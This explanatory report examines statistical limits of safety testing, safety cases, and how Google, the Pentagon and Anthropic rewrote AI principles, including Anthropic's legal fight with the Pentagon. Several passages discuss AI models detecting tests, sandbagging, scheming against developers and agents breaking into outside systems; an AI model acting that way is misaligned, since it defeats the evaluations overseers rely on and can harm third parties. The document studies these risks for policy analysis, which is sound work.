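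## Can tests show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough?

An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault can describe it and ask for a delay. It is harder to know what to conclude when the tests find nothing, because the system may be safe or the tests may have been too few. A few hundred tests can reveal a common fault, but showing that a very rare fault is rare enough can take millions, and even those would miss some of the most important failures.

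### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so testers can reject that value of *p*. The highest value they cannot reject is the one that satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. If the system fails once during testing, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

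Comparing common errors takes far fewer. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 15% of proposed targets without a certain program and 10% with it. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the test's *power*) and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

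The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Reviewing both groups at five minutes a case would take about 113 hours. Reviewing three million cases at the same pace would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working full-time for a year.

A developer can put three million automated prompts to a language model much faster than that, but a failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 100 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that users should expect less than one failure a year, testers would have to run about three years' worth of requests without a failure.

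### When tests differ from use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the failure rate stays the same. Testers must also be able to recognise a failure.

Test trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 dangerous questions and has a program reword each one 3,000 times, making three million prompts. If the model always treats different wordings of a question alike, the developer has effectively run only 1,000 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% rather than one in a million.

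Attackers cause a bigger problem because they do not choose prompts at random. If one phrase in a billion gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found the phrase could use it every time. The failure rate for random prompts would still be one in a billion, which would be useless for estimating the danger.

Conditions matter even without an opponent, since three million trials in open desert would not limit a targeting system's error rate in a city.

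A language model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. If it always detects tests and always behaves well in them, it will pass every trial however it behaves in use, so more trials of the same kind would add no evidence about that behaviour. Deliberately doing badly in a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability, is known as *sandbagging*.

### Ten billion hours of testing

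Engineers reached the limits of testing long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure. By the rule of three, they would need about 340 years without a failure to show that the software met the requirement.

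This calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and Butler and Finelli point out that a changing rate would require even more testing. Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

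Slow systems are an exception. If software makes only one decision a day and a tester can run each decision in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's method gives an expected test time of 1.3 years. Some decision-support software might qualify, but testers would need to know the right answer for about 400 million cases.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the same limit another way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If the only evidence is that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has about a 99% chance of getting through the next ten hours but only about an even chance of running for another 1,000. A clean record is good evidence about periods much shorter than the test, but poor evidence about longer ones. A program might meet a one-in-a-billion requirement, but nobody could show that by testing alone.

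### How aviation reaches one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets such requirements anyway. Its guidance on the safety of airliner systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, limits how often each type of failure may happen, based on how bad the failure would be.

| Severity | Example of the effect | Highest acceptable average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | Discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
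| **Major** | Distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| **Hazardous** | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| **Catastrophic** | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from a target of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each must happen no more than once in a billion hours.

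Manufacturers can calculate such figures from the failure rates of individual parts, which engineers can measure on a test rig. If each of two pumps fails about once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But this calculation is wrong if one burst pipe can disable both pumps, so the FAA treats failures with a common cause as a single failure. Manufacturers must also design the aircraft so that no single failure, however unlikely, is catastrophic.

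This works less well for software, because two copies of a program will make the same mistake given the same input. Butler and Finelli add that even programs written by separate teams may not fail independently. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems can be impossible and lets manufacturers use *development assurance* instead. This means systematically checking the requirements, design and code for errors, with stricter checks where a failure would do more harm. The FAA also says that numerical analysis should support engineering judgement, not replace it.

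One in a billion is therefore a design target for software, and regulators approve aircraft without a test confirming that the software meets it. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* reports that the Airbus A320 was certified even though the regulator's head of avionics admitted that officials could not fully verify its software.

Development assurance would be harder to apply to a language model. Developers can review the data and training methods, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can check each one against a written requirement.

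### The Pentagon's one in a million

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to follow *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's safety standard for all kinds of military equipment. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who buy military equipment, notes that the standard covers hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

Engineers record each hazard, meaning anything that could cause an accident, in a tracking system and rate its severity and probability. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could cause a single death or a loss of at least $10 million, and "improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A table combines the two ratings into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard counts as a medium risk if it is improbable and a high risk if it is frequent. An official must formally accept whatever risk remains.

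The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk, starting with a design that removes the hazard. Training and warnings can never justify classifying a hazard as "eliminated". By this rule, an autonomous weapon that might attack the wrong vehicle would still have that hazard on its record even if a well-trained operator were watching it.

A probability also needs a unit. For a weapon that operates for 10,000 hours, a one-in-a-million chance over its whole life is one in ten billion per hour, which is stricter than the FAA's limit. A one-in-a-million chance per hour is a thousand times looser than the FAA's limit. The standard therefore requires each programme to document the numerical definitions it uses.

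### Building a safety case

When engineers cannot test a claim directly, they can combine several kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). This invented example is for a model that the public can use only through the developer's website.

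| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Over the next six months, no more than 1 in 10,000 attempts by novices to get significant help with a biological weapon will succeed |
| **Argument** | To succeed, an attempt must get past the model's refusals, a classifier that screens requests, and staff who review suspicious accounts |
| **Evidence** | In separate tests, 10% of attempts got past the refusals, 1% got past the classifier and 10% got past the staff |
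| **Counter-evidence** | Every coded message that fooled the classifier also got past the refusals |

The claimed 1 in 10,000 comes from multiplying the three rates (0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10). But the counter-evidence shows that the first two safeguards fail together. The refusals then add no protection beyond the classifier's, and the estimate rises to 0.01 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000. Safety engineers call such an objection a *defeater*. The developer would have to add a safeguard that fails in different circumstances or make a weaker claim, and then test all the safeguards together.

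The claim does not cover someone who steals the model, or a new version that the developer releases after four months.

### Safety cases from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that scheming would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of one's own situation, and that the model lacked at least one of these. The evidence was mainly the model's poor performance on tests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, also cited the model's limited situational awareness as evidence that the risk of severe harm was low.

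Six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praises the company for publishing the case and finds it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. But the case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide anything, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

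The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes because of bad code. Neither company's staff were hiding anything. Both events were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, but the CrowdStrike failure is a good counterexample to the claim that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm.

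The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the necessary abilities on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in actual use. The company had also not ruled out sandbagging.

Two of the reviewers later helped to write a trial safety case for a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) supposed that the company wanted an AI agent to write the robots' software, and considered whether the agent might be scheming. The company could shut the agent down if it noticed the scheming, but they pointed out that the company might respond too slowly, the agent might become more capable in the meantime, and robots already sold would still contain the agent's code.

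The trial case includes a claimed probability of less than 1 in 40,000 that still lacks a justification. To support this figure by testing alone, the company would need about 120,000 independent trials without a failure. A safety case for the underlying model would also help, but according to the paper, frontier developers do not supply these to customers.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most frontier safety cases try to justify releasing a model the developer has already built. Engineers in other industries start the safety case at the beginning of the design and update it until the product leaves service. Aircraft are safe mainly because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. If a frontier developer starts its safety case a week before release, it has little chance of discovering that it should have trained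 the model differently.

### Do AI risk thresholds fall short?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies have borrowed the language of safety engineering without meeting its standards. In established practice, society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show that a particular system meets that threshold. Khlaaf and West take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, who recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for the risk from nuclear power. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks, but not decide which ones everyone else must accept. Frontier developers who write their own capability thresholds are both estimating the risks and deciding which ones others must accept.

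Khlaaf and West point out that Google DeepMind's first framework used safety cases to set targets for safeguards, when a safety case should show that a system meets an existing target. A developer that writes both the target and the safety case can choose a target it knows it can meet. They also criticise promises to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" that define neither the catastrophe nor its acceptable probability.

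For comparison, Khlaaf and West list the *safety integrity levels* that engineers use to specify how reliably a protective function must work. At level 1, the function can fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed. Each higher level cuts this tenfold, so at level 4 it can fail in no more than 0.01%. OpenAI's Astra has a 91.5% refusal rate, so it fails in 8.5% of cases and would just reach level 1. The comparison is rough because testers designed the attempts to succeed and the figure leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards.

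The strongest reply is that nobody knows how to list everything a general-purpose model could do wrong. An engineer can list the ways a brake might fail: it might engage too late, engage by itself or not engage at all. But a frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and attack computer networks, and its developers may not discover some of its abilities until after release. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that training models for general tasks adds to the failure modes that engineers must consider. Feakins and colleagues agree with much of their criticism, but write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. They ask, for example, whether it is always a hazard for a model to pursue a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended, or only when that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

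Established thresholds also have weaknesses. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Not every threshold came from democratic debate. Slides from 2005 hosted by NDIA, an American defence industry association, attribute the military's one-in-a-million threshold to a committee. The figure originated with munitions, where it had seemed "unapproachable".

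Khlaaf and West are right about military software that proposes targets. It has a defined use and a buyer who can list its hazards, so the supplier cannot avoid the work on the grounds that the underlying model is general-purpose. No list of hazards will be complete for a public chatbot, so it is reasonable to start from a few terrible outcomes. But the developer could set a numerical limit in advance, such as the largest acceptable share of skilled attackers who get past its safeguards within 100 hours of trying. An outside tester could show that the developer had exceeded this limit, although the limit would not be a probability of catastrophe.

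### What safety engineering leaves out

The aviation and military standards mainly concern accidents, while frontier AI developers worry most about people who cause harm on purpose. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider, and the Pentagon's standard defines a mishap as *unintentional* death, injury or damage. The Pentagon's definition clearly covers a missile that veers off course and kills villagers. It is less clear whether the definition covers a missile that hits the building its crew chose from an outdated file, because the weapon worked as designed.

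British safety law requires companies to make risks *as low as reasonably practicable*, so they can stop when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues point out that this weighing is awkward for existential catastrophe. If the harm is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability of it would seem to justify any precaution, however expensive, including never releasing the model.

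Safety engineers also cannot settle how to compare harms to different people. Starr described a value system in which it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. Others might add up the days and count the two as equal.

Even a very low error rate would not answer the objection to machines deciding who dies. A reliable surveillance system could still help a government imprison its critics, and greater accuracy would make it more effective for that purpose.

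The Pentagon's standard tells engineers to consider effects on the public. But when an official formally accepts a risk, the standard requires agreement from only one other party, a "user representative" from the armed forces, and nobody in that procedure represents the people who live near the target.

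## What holds an organisation to its own principles?

An organisation can rewrite the limits it sets for itself. Google, the Pentagon and Anthropic all did so between February 2025 and February 2026, and all three cited competition as a reason.

### Three rewritten lists

Google wrote its 2018 principles after an outcry over its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software that American forces later used in Iran. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by the privacy group EPIC, Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons. The promise was in a section titled "AI applications we will not pursue". Google later deleted the section, but *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quoted it from screenshots. Google had also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally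 accepted norms".

On 4 February 2025 Google removed both pledges. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the new commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security", according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

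Google's old pledge was more useful to outsiders because a single contract to build a weapon would clearly have broken it. Google could now sign that contract, and a critic would have to argue about whether the oversight was "appropriate".

The Pentagon changed what "Responsible AI" means without repealing its five principles, and GAO's auditors were still checking its progress on them in October 2026. The new meaning comes from a strategy memo that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Department of War, 2026). The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, would no longer use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and would avoid models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. Officials had 90 days to set benchmarks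 for "model objectivity" and 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

In 2020 the department promised to minimise unintended bias, which would cover a sensor that fails to detect people in wheelchairs. The 2026 memo addresses political slant in a model's answers, so a model could pass every objectivity test and still fail to detect those people. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy leaves out the ethical use of AI.

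Hegseth's main reason was speed, because he considers military AI a race. In the memo, he tells the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". It does not mention the five principles, but they are department policy, not statute, so the board could presumably waive requirements based on them. The under secretary also oversees the office that writes the department's guidance on responsible AI.

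The memo is much more precise about speed than about errors. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, which an auditor could check by comparing two dates. The memo sets no comparable limit on how often a model may be wrong.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required it to pause training if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic sets out measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

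Anthropic's main argument is that one developer's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also gave more practical reasons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high. It had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

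Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks and it has not yet matched them. Neither applies in a close race where even one of those competitors has not contained the risks, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

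In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The argument about rivals is serious, but Anthropic could equally have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. If the company had written then that it would pause only if others did too, nobody could have relied on it to pause alone.

### Who has to agree to a change?

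Anthropic has the most formal procedure of the three. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. This makes changes easy to see but does not slow them down much. Anthropic lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

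A waiting period would make a promise harder to drop when it becomes inconvenient. For example, a developer could apply stricter rules immediately but delay weaker ones by 90 days and never apply them to models already in training. Anthropic could not then have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, as it did in May 2025. Correcting a rule that was too strict by mistake would also take 90 days, so the board might need the power to make emergency exceptions, publishing its reason each time.

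### Two uses that Anthropic refused

On the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth to discuss two other limits, which the company kept. The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

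Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

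Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave some six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here."

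### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Statute** | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
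| **Ruling** | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| **Main reason** | The government was punishing criticism, gave no fair hearing and misused the statute | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

In California, Judge Rita Lin focused on the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk as the risk that an *adversary* may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government then argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only ground for calling the company a risk.

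The majority in Washington gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

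Anthropic would agree that Claude can be unpredictable, since that was its reason for keeping the model out of autonomous weapons. But if unpredictability alone made a supplier a security risk, the Pentagon would have to exclude every frontier developer.

The rulings conflict more in their reasoning than in their practical effect. The 2018 act allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems, but the California court found that it was unlawful to impose the wider bans on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business. The judge also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for use in a weapon.

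On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

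### Should the supplier or the government decide?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president whose wars they oppose but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Commanders also need to know that a tool will be available when they need it. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception. If that is accurate, it is the weakest part of Anthropic's position, because no officer should have to call a supplier during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to one that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

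Anthropic replies that it was describing the limits of its own product, as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an engine above a certain altitude. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. "Lawful" is also a weak limit here, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack and no treaty bans such weapons. Much of what Anthropic refused could therefore be lawful.

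Both sides accept that the Pentagon may buy from another supplier, which is a sensible way to settle most such disagreements. But this also limits what one company's principles can achieve. When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with another supplier. A refusal can still make the government defend a use in public, as Anthropic's did, but a company loses much more by refusing if the government can also cut off its other customers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

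Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, Anthropic would have had trouble enforcing them. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means to block a prohibited use. It would probably learn of a breach from a journalist or a whistleblower. A stronger contract would let an inspector with a security clearance sample the logs and report only whether anyone had used the model for either prohibited purpose.

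The two sides could test the claim about reliability together. They could agree on an error rate for a particular weapon in a particular setting, and the limit would lapse once the model met it. The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude made no mistakes.

### What the president's memorandum requires

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. Three of its requirements bear on the dispute:

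- **Vendor control.** Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Assurance.** Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance, to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

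Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, as far as the law permits, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Anthropic already seems to meet the vendor-control rule in the technical sense, because it could not disable or change a deployed model. It is less clear whether a contractual limit also "prevents use", but agencies could easily read the rule that way.

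The memorandum defines its assurance terms, which is an improvement on most lists of principles. But its definition of reliability, unlike the US standards institute's, does not specify a time period. The memorandum also sets no error rates and leaves testing methods to later documents.

Agencies and presidential advisers check compliance, and nobody outside the government can sue over a breach, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights. EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, are more positive. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, they welcome the emphasis on testing and on a responsible chain of command. But Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House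 to carry it out, and Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits in law, since the memorandum does not settle who decides what counts as lawful. The Barrier Removal Board would also have no power over a statute.

### What outsiders can enforce

A company that openly drops a voluntary promise usually breaks no law. The table compares rules that an organisation cannot simply rewrite.

| Constraint | Duty | Inspector | Penalty |
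|---|---|---|---|
| **Law of armed conflict** | Spare civilians and take precautions in attack | Mostly the state's own armed forces; sometimes UN investigators or international prosecutors | Prison for war crimes; reparations from states |
| **EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models** | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale |
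| **California's frontier AI law** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **US consumer-protection law** | Do not deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Court orders, refunds and, in some cases, fines |
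| **UN decision of November 2026** | None yet on weapons; governments will negotiate rules | None | None |

The law of armed conflict carries the heaviest penalties but has the weakest inspection. The UN mission that investigated the school strike in Minab could publish its conclusions but could not make the Pentagon hand over its targeting records. Prosecutors usually have to prove that a person acted with intent or, in some courts, recklessly. If an analyst trusted a wrong recommendation, a commander trusted the analyst and the supplier never saw the target, there may be nobody to convict. The International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies, and the United States is not a member.

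The EU's AI Act provides for the strongest inspection of frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and restrict or withdraw it. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents broke into outside systems during tests. Those cases may show how far the powers extend, because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

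The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer sells the same model to the public and to an army, the Commission can inspect it because of its civilian use, but cannot regulate how the army uses it to choose targets. A version built only for the army would probably fall outside the Act altogether. The exclusion reflects EU governments' decision to keep defence largely under national control, and none of them has to carry out its own inspections instead.

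California's law comes closest to making companies keep their own promises. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its published safety framework or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't penalise a developer for dropping a commitment from its framework, but if the change is significant, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

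A company can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law covers. Anthropic handles California's requirements in a separate compliance framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The compliance framework is therefore the first place to check which commitments the state can enforce.

The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, which the developer earns in about 11 days.

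Consumer-protection law can apply to any public claim, including a published principle. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, an education company that had rented out customers' personal information after promising not to share it. The company had then changed its privacy policy to allow this, and the FTC objected to it applying the new policy to data it had already collected. By analogy, a developer might be free to weaken its policy for future customers but not to break a promise that existing customers had relied on.

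The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena can obtain internal records that a volunteer evaluator might never see. That month eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press. California followed in November with a suit over the Hugging Face break-in, which it called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Courts have not yet ruled on these claims, and OpenAI defends its protections for young users as "industry-leading". Such cases can compensate people or change a product, but most come after the harm has occurred, and consumer protection does not extend to civilians in a war zone.

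Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty there. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and they would still have to agree on who could inspect weapons whose most important part is software.
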